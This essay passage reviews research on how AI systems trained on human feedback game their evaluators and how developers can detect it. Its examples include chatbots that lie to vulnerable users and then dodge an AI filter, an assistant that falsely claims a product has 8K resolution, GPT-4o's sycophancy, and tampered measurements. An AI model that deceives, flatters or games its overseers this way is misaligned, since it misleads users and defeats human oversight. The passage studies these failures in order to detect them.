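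Such behaviour hardly affects the average conflict rate. Suppose that 2 per cent of conversations are with vulnerable users and all of these are gamed, and that channels conflict on 60 per cent of gamed conversations and 14 per cent of others, as in the earlier example. The overall conflict rate would rise by only 0.9 percentage points, and the developer would need about 11,000 conversations to detect it. A dozen conversations with vulnerable users would usually be enough, but the developer would first have to identify those users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the problem in the experiment with 2 per cent vulnerable users, where the trained chatbot's results were no different from the original model's.

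Williams and colleagues also added a second source of feedback to the training, an AI judge that read the conversations and removed the harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. This often reduced the harm. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started talking people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Both the users and the judge accepted this behaviour, so the disagreement between them would have shrunk even though the users still had no tickets.

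Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data made the standard tests even more misleading. The chatbot looked safer on them, but its harmful behaviour barely decreased, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data.

The study's main weakness is that it involved no real users. The researchers admit that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic, especially in a setting where users took harmful advice and then enjoyed the result. They argue that the findings matter as long as a small minority of real users sometimes reward bad behaviour, because a small minority was enough for the chatbot to learn it.

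### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

Researchers can also write the tricks themselves and see which channel they affect. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested four AI judges from the Llama and Qwen families. Each judge first compared pairs of chatbot answers. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to leave its facts and mistakes alone. The judges switched to the rewritten answer about 35 per cent of the time when they compared the pair again, but their preference changed only 9 per cent of the time when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. The rates ranged from 25.5 to 42.5 per cent for comparisons and from 7 to 12 per cent for scores, depending on the judge and the trick.

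The gap probably overstates how much better scores are than direct comparisons. The researchers always rewrote the losing answer, so when it had lost narrowly, almost any change in wording could have reversed the result. Frequent ties can also make scores look more stable, since a judge that gave every answer a 5 would never change its preference. When two answers were equally good, their scores tied 85 to 93 per cent of the time, while direct comparisons tied only 2 to 7 per cent.

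However, another experiment suggests that the scores weren't simply insensitive. The researchers wrote answers that broke one, two or three formatting rules that a computer could check, and made these faulty answers more assertive. The comparisons then became much less accurate at identifying the answer that followed the rules, especially when the other answer broke only one or two, while the scores stayed about as accurate as before.

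If a system trained on comparisons learned to sound assertive, it would win more comparisons, but its scores would often tie with the previous version's. A developer who counted only strict reversals would miss much of this. Counting ties as well would cause false alarms, because a real improvement can also win comparisons while its scores tie. In Landesberg's study, when GPT-5 gave two answers equal scores, it usually picked the better one in a direct comparison.

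### Whether scores are harder to fool

A channel that a trick doesn't affect may also fail to reveal a bias. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, tested six AI judges of recorded speech. They made clips 6 decibels louder and changed nothing else. All five judges that could compare clips preferred the louder ones, which won 58 per cent of the time on average, with ties counted as half a win. The scores showed this preference much less clearly. One judge gave the louder clips slightly higher scores, while another gave identical scores even though it preferred the louder clips in comparisons. When they added a second of silence to each end of a clip, one judge's scores hardly changed, but the padded clip won only 7 per cent of its comparisons.

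Huo and colleagues also asked 15 people to compare some of the clips:

| First clip compared with second | First clip preferred, AI judges | First clip preferred, people |
|---|---|---|
| Louder against normal | 58% | 61% |
| Fuller wording against concise wording | 71% | 55% |
| Happy delivery against neutral delivery | 53% | 41% |

A developer who compared the AI judges with people would notice that the judges overvalued fuller wording and happy delivery. The developer would miss the preference for loud clips, because people share it. Huo and colleagues could identify this preference as a bias only because they had made the clips themselves and knew that nothing but the volume differed.

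Their results don't contradict those of Tripathi and colleagues. Comparisons seem to be more sensitive than scores to every difference, relevant or not. That makes them useful for uncovering a bias in a controlled test but risky as a reward, because a system can keep exploiting the bias. Huo and colleagues recommend using both comparisons and scores, and presenting each pair in both orders.

There is less evidence that scores are ever easier to fool than comparisons. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that GPT-4o picked the better answer 90.5 per cent of the time when it compared answers directly and 88 per cent when it scored them separately. Smaller judges often did better with scores, and one version of Llama reached at best 79.3 per cent with scores and 74.2 per cent with comparisons. The study measured accuracy on ordinary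 answers, not resistance to tricks. But Tripathi and colleagues didn't test GPT models as judges, so the GPT-4o result is still a reason for caution about their preference for scores.

Scores also have a weakness, because a fluent wrong answer may be more convincing without a correct answer beside it. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study and the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' study judged one output or conversation at a time, and the trained systems exploited both groups. But neither study collected comparisons of the same outputs, so it is unclear whether comparisons would have worked better.

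A developer therefore can't assume that either channel is safe. Scoring answers separately may expose a habit of sounding assertive that a system learned from comparisons, and comparing its answers with a careful one may expose flattery it learned from thumbs-up ratings.

### When every measurement is wrong

A program that should add two numbers but doubles the first one instead will still pass tests that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. The tests agree with each other even though the program is wrong.

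*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets for testing whether detectors can recognise measurement tampering, which means making several measurements look good without achieving the result they are supposed to measure. In one dataset, a short computer program represents a vault containing a diamond, which a robber may take. Three measurements check whether the diamond is still there by recording how shiny the shiniest object is, how hard the hardest object is, and whether a printed list of the contents includes a diamond. In one case, all three indicate that the diamond is safe even though it is gone, because the vault contains a rock that is just as hard and other lines of code have altered the shine reading and the printed list.

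In the harder part of the training data for this task, the diamond was safe and all the measurements were positive in 40 per cent of cases. In another 10 per cent, all the measurements were positive but the diamond was gone. The measurements disagreed in 15 per cent of cases and were all negative in the remaining 35 per cent. An alarm triggered by disagreement between measurements would flag the 15 per cent but miss every case of successful tampering. The diamond would be gone in one in five of the cases where all the measurements were positive. The researchers chose these proportions, so the figures don't show how common tampering would be in practice.

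Conflicts between measurements can help detect tampering that causes no conflict. Roger and colleagues assumed that failed tampering, which leaves the measurements inconsistent, looks similar to successful tampering. They trained a language model to predict the measurements, then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to distinguish inconsistent cases from simple cases without tampering. When they applied the classifier to cases where all the measurements were positive, it beat simple baselines on three of the four datasets, though on most it fell well short of a detector trained on the true answers. It did worse than the baselines on the fourth dataset, which tested whether programs were correct.

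The datasets are artificial, and the researchers wrote or generated the tampering themselves instead of training a system to do it. The method also needs to learn from failed tampering attempts, and a system that always succeeded, or that tampered only when it could succeed, would produce none.

A developer could try something similar with human feedback, although this would be a new use of the method. Answers on which annotators' rankings and experts' reviews conflict might share a feature, such as invented quotations. The developer could then look for that feature in answers that both groups liked.

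### Why conflict tells a developer more than agreement

A conflict that grows during training is better evidence of gaming than one present from the start. A confusing rating scale or a misread demonstration would cause conflict before training too, and more training wouldn't usually make it worse. The conflict can also grow for other reasons, such as annotators coming to trust the system more. The developer can reduce that risk by having people judge old and new outputs without knowing which are which, as Wen and colleagues did.

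A result is much harder to interpret when the conflict doesn't grow. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that training has led to gaming. If it hasn't, there is still a 5 per cent chance that the conflict rate will rise enough to set off the alarm. The table shows how the developer's belief should change, depending on how likely the second channel is to expose gaming.

| Chance that the second channel exposes gaming | Probability of gaming if conflict grows | Probability of gaming if it doesn't |
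|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 3% |
| 50% | 71% | 12% |
| 10% | 33% | 19% |

Agreement between the channels is reassuring if the second channel is good at exposing gaming. If it exposes only a tenth of cases, agreement lowers the probability of gaming only from 20 to 19 per cent. A growing conflict still raises that probability to 33 per cent, so even a poor check is worth taking seriously when it finds one.

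The developer usually doesn't know which row applies, and training can move a system down the table. Tricks that work only on the annotators will cause conflict between the channels, and a developer who retrains until the conflict disappears may be left with tricks that work in both. The booking chatbot changed this way when the AI judge started to filter its training data.

A developer can estimate how likely the second channel is to expose gaming by planting outputs that are known to be bad but that annotators have already approved. Wrong answers with persuasive arguments, like those in Wen and colleagues' study, would work. If expert reviewers reject 45 out of 50, agreement between experts and annotators is some evidence against gaming, at least for tricks of that kind. If the experts reject only 5, the developer needs a different check.

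## User approval against other evidence in deployed chatbots

In April 2025, OpenAI was about to release an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users liked the update, but OpenAI's own expert testers had doubts. The company sided with the users and released it, then began withdrawing it three days later.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update made the company's chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The chatbot also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

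OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment and describes no training run without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the problem that signal caused. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI's teams later blamed the heavy weight they had given to conversations that users liked.

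OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before the release. Some came from an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a small number of users and compares its results with the existing version's.

| Check | Result | Could it have revealed sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | Only by luck, because none of the release tests tracked it |
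| A/B test with users | Users liked the update | No, because flattery would improve the result |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said it felt slightly off | Yes, if the testers could say what was wrong |

The A/B test was worth little as evidence here, although it looks like the most direct. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and usage. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the update's answers and were more likely to come back daily. A flattering chatbot would produce the same results, and OpenAI had trained the update on the same kind of thumbs data. Comparing users' ratings with their rankings probably wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since both came from the people the chatbot was flattering. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) quotes the researcher John Schulman as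 saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer.

User approval and other evidence had conflicted before, though more mildly. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. According to passages that ziyunli reproduces online, early versions trained heavily on such signals did well with users but hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some staff warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe. People may reasonably prefer a clearer or friendlier answer even if its science is no better, so the flat test scores weren't in themselves evidence of harm.

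OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and complaints began at once. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day. The public complaints may have differed from the A/B results partly because people were now reading one another's conversations, and praise that pleases the person who receives it can look absurd to other readers.

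Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late March version OpenAI rolled back to was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it to avoid losing gains in maths, science and coding. A developer who compares each update only with the one before can miss a gradual increase in sycophancy.

### What the testers' warning was worth

OpenAI now says that launching was the wrong decision and that the testers had noticed something its other measurements missed. Their warning was less clear at the time than this suggests. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. A chatbot can feel slightly off for reasons other than sycophancy, such as being too chatty, too cold or just unfamiliar.

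Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a different account. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told them that the update had seemed off to the team, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Their article places this before the launch decision. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem but didn't record it in the formal review. If the employees are right, the warning was much more specific than OpenAI's post suggests.

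Even a vague warning from testers has some value, but its value depends on how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. Lambert writes that weird models are common and that identifying what is wrong with them is hard. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault and testers object to 80 per cent of the faulty ones. If they also object to 30 per cent of the sound ones, an update they object to has a 23 per cent chance of a serious fault. If they object to only 5 per cent of the sound ones, the chance is 64 per cent. In its post, OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had raised similar doubts, and it had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, too few to estimate this well.

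The good A/B result shouldn't have lowered either figure much if the suspected fault was flattery, because users were at least as likely to approve of a flattering update as of a sound one. A 23 per cent chance of a serious fault is high for a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used each week, and it would have justified a short delay to test for sycophancy. The diagnosis was harder than it looks in hindsight, but there was already reason to check further. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

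### Ratings before and after the outcome

The thumbs data recorded what people thought during or just after a conversation. Many answers are useful only if they lead to good decisions, which people can't judge until later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that someone who rates advice immediately is rating a prediction, and that the chatbot can influence this prediction. In simplified form:

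Immediate approval = Σ b(s) × U(s)

Approval in hindsight = Σ P(s) × U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as a television having or lacking a certain resolution, and U(s) is the value of buying the television in that state. The buyer's belief after talking to the chatbot is b(s), while P(s) comes from evidence that the chatbot's answer can't change. Suppose the right television is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. If the chatbot raises the buyer's confidence that this is the right television from 50 to 90 per cent, immediate approval rises from 0 to 0.8, even though the television is the same.

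Liang and colleagues trained two versions of a shopping assistant, with another AI model playing the shoppers. That model compared the assistant's answers either right after the conversation or after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase. In these simulations, training on the immediate judgments raised satisfaction but lowered the real value of the purchases. One assistant falsely claimed that two products met a customer's requirement for 8K resolution.

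The researchers then recruited 200 people online, half for each version. Each person received a requirement, asked the assistant about three products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after outcomes |
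|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The true value was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid, so the best decision scored 1.

The two assistants' first ratings differed by much less than sampling error, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have thought the assistants equally good. For the assistant trained on immediate judgments, the first ratings also had no significant correlation with the true value of people's decisions. The second ratings, which the same people gave on the same form after learning one more fact, exposed the problem.

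This was a favourable test for later ratings. Nobody spent their own money, and the second rating came as soon as the researchers revealed whether the product was suitable. The assistant also had access to the right answer, so a bad purchase was usually a fair reason to mark it down. Real outcomes also depend on luck, so someone who follows sensible investment advice can still lose money and blame the adviser, which would make later ratings noisier. Once a developer trains on later ratings, as Liang and colleagues did, those ratings are no longer a held-out channel. The researchers could still check the result against the true value of each decision, which the training didn't use.

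### People who liked being told they were right

Personal advice from a chatbot may harm someone other than the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict taken from the online forum Reddit, where users had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own in eight rounds of live chat with an AI model that either endorsed their actions or didn't.

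The table shows how the supportive replies changed people's answers on scales from 1 to 7, compared with the critical replies.

| Experiment | Quality of the reply | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

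People gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. Participants also wrote practice letters to the other person in the conflict, and they apologised or admitted fault in 75 per cent of letters after a critical reply and 50 per cent after a supportive one. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions and the content of these letters, but didn't observe whether anyone treated another person worse.

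The experiments also had no neutral condition, because participants often read replies meant to be neutral as approval. Without one, the results can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them apologetic. In the live chat, nobody heard the other side of the story, so some of the people who refused to make amends may have been right.

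In the second experiment, people rated a reply 0.64 points higher if they thought a person had written it, although AI had written all of them. The authorship label made no significant difference to how much the reply influenced their view of the conflict. A chatbot's ratings could therefore fall because users had become more suspicious of AI, even if its flattery still influenced them as much as before.

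A developer can't easily find out whether a user apologised after a dispute, but it can compare the chatbot's judgement with that of people who have no stake in the dispute. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 widely used models 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. However, a model that always blamed the poster would have got a perfect score, so a test for release decisions would also need disputes in which the poster was right.

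### Thumbs on real conversations

The experiments by Liang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues show the effects of flattery and false reassurance under controlled conditions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar conflict in real use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They studied conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, replace their moral judgments or lead them to act against their values. Examples include Claude confirming that a user is the target of a conspiracy, declaring a user's partner toxic, and scripting messages to a romantic interest word for word.

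Severe cases were rare. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. To study approval, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An AI model classified the conversations in both sets.

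Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. When the text contained signs that harm had actually occurred, approval was below average if people seemed to have acted against their values or adopted moral judgments that weren't their own, but still above average if they seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

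These results partly follow from how the researchers identified harm, which they could see only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. A user who writes "I should have listened to my intuition", one sign of a regretted action, is likely to press thumbs-down, while a user who writes "you've opened my eyes", one sign of a false belief, is likely to press thumbs-up. The drop in approval is therefore weaker evidence than the drop in Liang and colleagues' experiment, where every buyer learned the outcome before rating again.

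The result for false beliefs still suggests that later ratings expose bad advice only when people find out that it was bad. Liang and colleagues told buyers whether the product was suitable. Nobody tells a user who falsely believes that the neighbours are spying on them that the belief is wrong, and that user may remain grateful to the chatbot for years.

The thumbs data have other weaknesses. Anthropic notes that people who give feedback may not be typical users and tend to rate conversations they found especially good or bad. No one knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. But the researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, so a mix of popular and unpopular topics doesn't explain it.

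Sharma and colleagues also tested whether Anthropic's training signal favoured such answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit them, sampled 32 answers to each, and used a standard reward model, trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best. This made the risky answers neither much more nor much less common, so the reward model didn't favour them as users apparently did, but it did little to filter them out. The AI grader was noisy, sometimes classifying answers differently for no apparent reason.

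### How developers use approval now

Sharma and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that human feedback "continues to play a central role" in training after the initial stage. Developers now often combine it with artificial examples based on written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec. These principles can discourage flattery even when users reward it, but Sharma and colleagues don't say how much weight each source gets or which prevails when they conflict.

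OpenAI has been more explicit about release decisions. In a post after the rollback, it promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only a tester's judgment and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try new models early. The post doesn't specify how strong or widespread an objection must be to stop a release.

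User approval and expert judgment conflicted again later in 2025, this time over a model that experts preferred. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, released in August, was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports that by December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for "better use of user signals".

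This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, since a company can train on user feedback and still let testers block a release. A drop in approval can also reveal a real fault, such as needless coldness towards people in no danger. But the company had a commercial reason to give approval more weight just after experts had judged the less popular model safer.

Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss harm that builds up over many conversations. It suggests studying each user's patterns over time. This could also show whether people who approved of advice in one conversation expressed regret about it in a later one.

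## Conflicts that are not errors

The users who missed GPT-4o and the psychiatrists who preferred GPT-5 may both have been right, because the users knew how a conversation felt and the psychiatrists knew what it could do to someone who was ill. Feedback channels can also conflict without any of them being wrong, if they collect answers to different questions or collect answers to the same question from different people.

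### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Changing the question can reverse a person's preference between the same options. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) showed this with pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94.

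In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each of 12 pairs. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. In the six pairs for which Lichtenstein and Slovic report detailed results, the students chose the safe bet about half the time, but in 83 per cent of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6 per cent of the time.

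Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win, because it is already in dollars, and then reduce it too little for the odds and the possible loss. This inflates the price much more for a bet with a $16 prize than for one with a $4 prize. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so people can compare odds with odds. One participant said that a bet's value changed when it was alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

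Random slips can't explain these results. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to fit a model in which people have the same true preference in both tasks and sometimes report the opposite. No error rates fitted, and the closest version of the model predicts equal numbers of reversals in both directions. In the same six pairs, people chose the other bet but put a higher price on the long shot in 42.5 per cent of answers, and did the opposite in 3.1 per cent. Their paper *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same kind of reversal among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

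The imbalance here was about 14 to 1 even though nobody had trained anything to please the students, so one-sided conflict is not in itself a sign of gamed feedback.

### Whether reversals are mistakes

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested the objection that people would correct their reversals if they noticed them. Fourteen students played for real money, making every choice and naming every price three times. Before the final round, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers, but eleven still reversed at least one preference.

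The experimenter then pointed out the inconsistency to those eleven students. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more gave in when the experimenter described a money pump, a series of trades that exploits the inconsistency. Suppose a student prices the long shot at $7 and the safe bet at $4, but would rather play the safe bet. The experimenter can sell the student the long shot for $7, swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for $4. The student is then $3 poorer and holds neither bet. The last two students refused to change anything and said their answers reflected how they felt.

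Nine of the eleven people gave up at least part of a reversal, which supports the objection. But the experimenter pressed harder the longer they resisted, and some may have changed an answer just to end the interview. A correction also doesn't prove that the other answer was right.

Lichtenstein and Slovic don't insist that the behaviour is irrational. A rough way of setting prices saves effort and may do little harm, as long as nobody sets out to exploit it. This defence is weaker for feedback that trains an AI system. Training favours whatever scores well, including outputs that score well because people take shortcuts, so an otherwise harmless inconsistency can do real damage in a reward model.

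### Weights that depend on the task

Prices aren't ratings, and Lichtenstein and Slovic's earlier work suggested that ratings of how attractive a bet is depend mostly on the odds, as choices do. The gambling results therefore don't show that ratings and rankings will conflict. A more general explanation comes from Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. They propose that the weight people give to each feature of an option depends on the task. In simplified form, for an answer with two features:

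Value = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × readability

Suppose answer A scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for readability, and answer B scores 6 and 7. If accuracy gets 70% of the weight and readability 30%, A's overall score is 6.8 and B's is 6.3. If the two are weighted equally, A's is 6.0 and B's is 6.5. Someone who uses the first weighting for rankings and the second for ratings will rank A higher but rate B higher, without misjudging either answer.

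The evidence comes mainly from matching tasks, in which people fill in a missing number to make two options equally good. *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice* (Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment in which participants decided how many home runs one baseball player would need to be as valuable as another with a different batting average. When they later chose between the two players they had made equal, they tended to pick the one with the higher batting average, which they considered the more important statistic. People seem to give the most important feature extra weight when they choose, perhaps because doing so makes the choice easier to justify.

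Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that the most important feature counts for more when people choose between options than when they match them by adjusting one until it is as good as the other. Ratings fall in between, so the difference should be smaller between rankings and ratings than between rankings and matching. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* attributes the effect to the purpose of the task, because people give the most important feature more weight when they have to tell options apart than when they have to make them equal.

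Erlandsson and colleagues found such a conflict in medical dilemmas. Between 88 and 95 per cent of participants said that a project saving men would have to save as many people as one saving women to be equally good. When the same participants had to choose between two such projects, over 80 per cent chose to save the women. They may have had a preference they didn't want to put into numbers, or they may have valued both groups equally and all broken the tie the same way.

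The two explanations have different implications, but a reward model trained on the choices would be the same under either. In the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, winning 80 per cent of comparisons means a reward difference of about 1.4. A system could therefore learn a marked preference for saving women, even though nearly all the people who made the choices had said there should be no such preference. Allowing ties would help here, although ties can hide real differences in quality, as they did in Landesberg's study.

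### One option or two

People usually rate outputs one at a time and rank them side by side. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, showed that this difference alone can reverse a preference. He showed 116 students one or both of two second-hand music dictionaries and asked them all to answer on the same scale, the price they would pay. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the dictionary that looked new tended to offer more.

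Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. When people see a second dictionary, they can compare the number of entries.

Hsee tested this by making a feature easier or harder to judge. In one experiment, students priced two CD players. One had less distortion (0.003 per cent, against 0.01 per cent) and the other held more discs (20, against 5). Students who saw both offered more for the one with less distortion, but among students who saw only one, the 20-disc player received higher offers. When Hsee told another group that most players had between 0.002 and 0.012 per cent distortion, the reversal disappeared, and students preferred the player with less distortion whether they saw one player or both.

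The number of options people judge at once may explain some reversals between choosing and pricing. According to *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, in both tasks people preferred riskier gambles when they judged gambles separately and safer ones when they judged them together.

Raters who see a chatbot answer alone can probably judge its tone and layout easily, but not its completeness. A reader who sees one list of side effects can't easily tell that three are missing, but a second, longer list makes the gap obvious. If this is right, a developer could reduce the conflict by telling raters what a complete answer should contain, much as Hsee told students about the normal range of distortion.

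It isn't obvious which way of judging is better. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, points out that the experiments don't settle whether either is reliable. Most people would agree that a dictionary's contents matter more than its cover, which favours comparing dictionaries side by side. But comparison can magnify trivial differences, such as the extra volume that swayed the judges of recorded speech. Chatbot users normally see one answer at a time, so separate ratings may predict their satisfaction better, while comparisons may reveal faults that users wouldn't notice.

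### Recognising an answer one couldn't write

Judging is easier than writing, so a person may correctly prefer the system's answer to their own. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that human demonstrations are rarely optimal, and the standard human model treats the shortfall as random error. But a lack of skill biases every demonstration in the same direction, so ten more answers from the same writer would fall short too.

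Demonstrations and rankings can conflict often even if the system writes no better than the person. Suppose the person's and the system's answers have the same average quality and the same spread. The person writes one answer, and the system writes eight and shows the best. Each of the nine answers is equally likely to be the best, so a person who judges perfectly will prefer the system's answer eight times out of nine. A developer who assumes that people prefer what they demonstrate would see a conflict rate of 89 per cent, even though the feedback contains no mistakes. With 64 answers to choose from, as in Bansal and colleagues' test, the rate would be 98 per cent.

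Rankings deserve more trust in such cases, but only if people can recognise quality, which the readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment often couldn't. In the ibuprofen example, the doctors may write dull prose, but their answers contain knowledge that the lay annotators can't recognise. An ability gap is therefore a more plausible explanation for a conflict over style than for one over facts.

### Helpful answers and safe ones

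Developers often ask people to judge several qualities and then reduce the results to a single label. UltraFeedback's original scores cover helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but a popular version records only which of two answers won. *Helpful or Safe?* compares these labels with the outputs of three automatic scorers on 500 random pairs. Two general-purpose reward models matched the labels on 73.0 and 74.6 per cent of pairs. A scorer trained to judge safety matched them on only 45.2 per cent, slightly below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

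The study takes this as a sign that the labels contain a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. The evidence for a conflict is weaker than the gap between 73 and 45 per cent suggests. Many requests have no bearing on safety, and on those a safety scorer might agree with the labels half the time by chance. If the scorer disagreed with the label on about 10 per cent of the pairs and matched it by chance on half of the rest, it would agree 45 per cent of the time. The result fits a real conflict over a small share of answers and no relationship for most of them.

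People also see good and bad qualities in the same answer. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. Of the answers rated emotionally aware, 20.8 per cent were also rated toxic and 33.5 per cent stereotypically biased. An annotator giving such an answer one overall score must decide which quality matters more, and may decide differently when ranking it.

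Mixing labels that people gave for different reasons can make a system less safe. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others chose the more harmless one. The researchers trained reward models on each set of labels and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer).

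| Labels used for training | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picked the more helpful answer to an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Neither group of annotators had made a mistake. The problem came from combining their labels without giving the reward model the question each label answered.

### People who want different things

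Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but isn't given to the reward model, including who gave the feedback. In their main example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students with low incomes. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which saves most users a little time but leaves the others without information they need to afford college.

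Rankings and ratings can give opposite results here. Suppose 80 per cent of students are well off and everyone scores two answers from 0 to 100:

| | Answer with grant information | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Well-off students | 60 | 65 |
| Students with low incomes | 95 | 20 |
| Average | 67 | 56 |

The answer without the information wins 80 per cent of comparisons, but the answer with it has the higher average score. The arithmetic resembles Casper and colleagues' example of an annotator who often overlooks an answer's merits, but here nobody has overlooked anything. A coarser scale can hide the conflict. On a five-point scale, if the well-off students prefer the answer without the information by one point, the other students can prefer the answer with it by at most four, so it can at best tie on average score.

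Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer:
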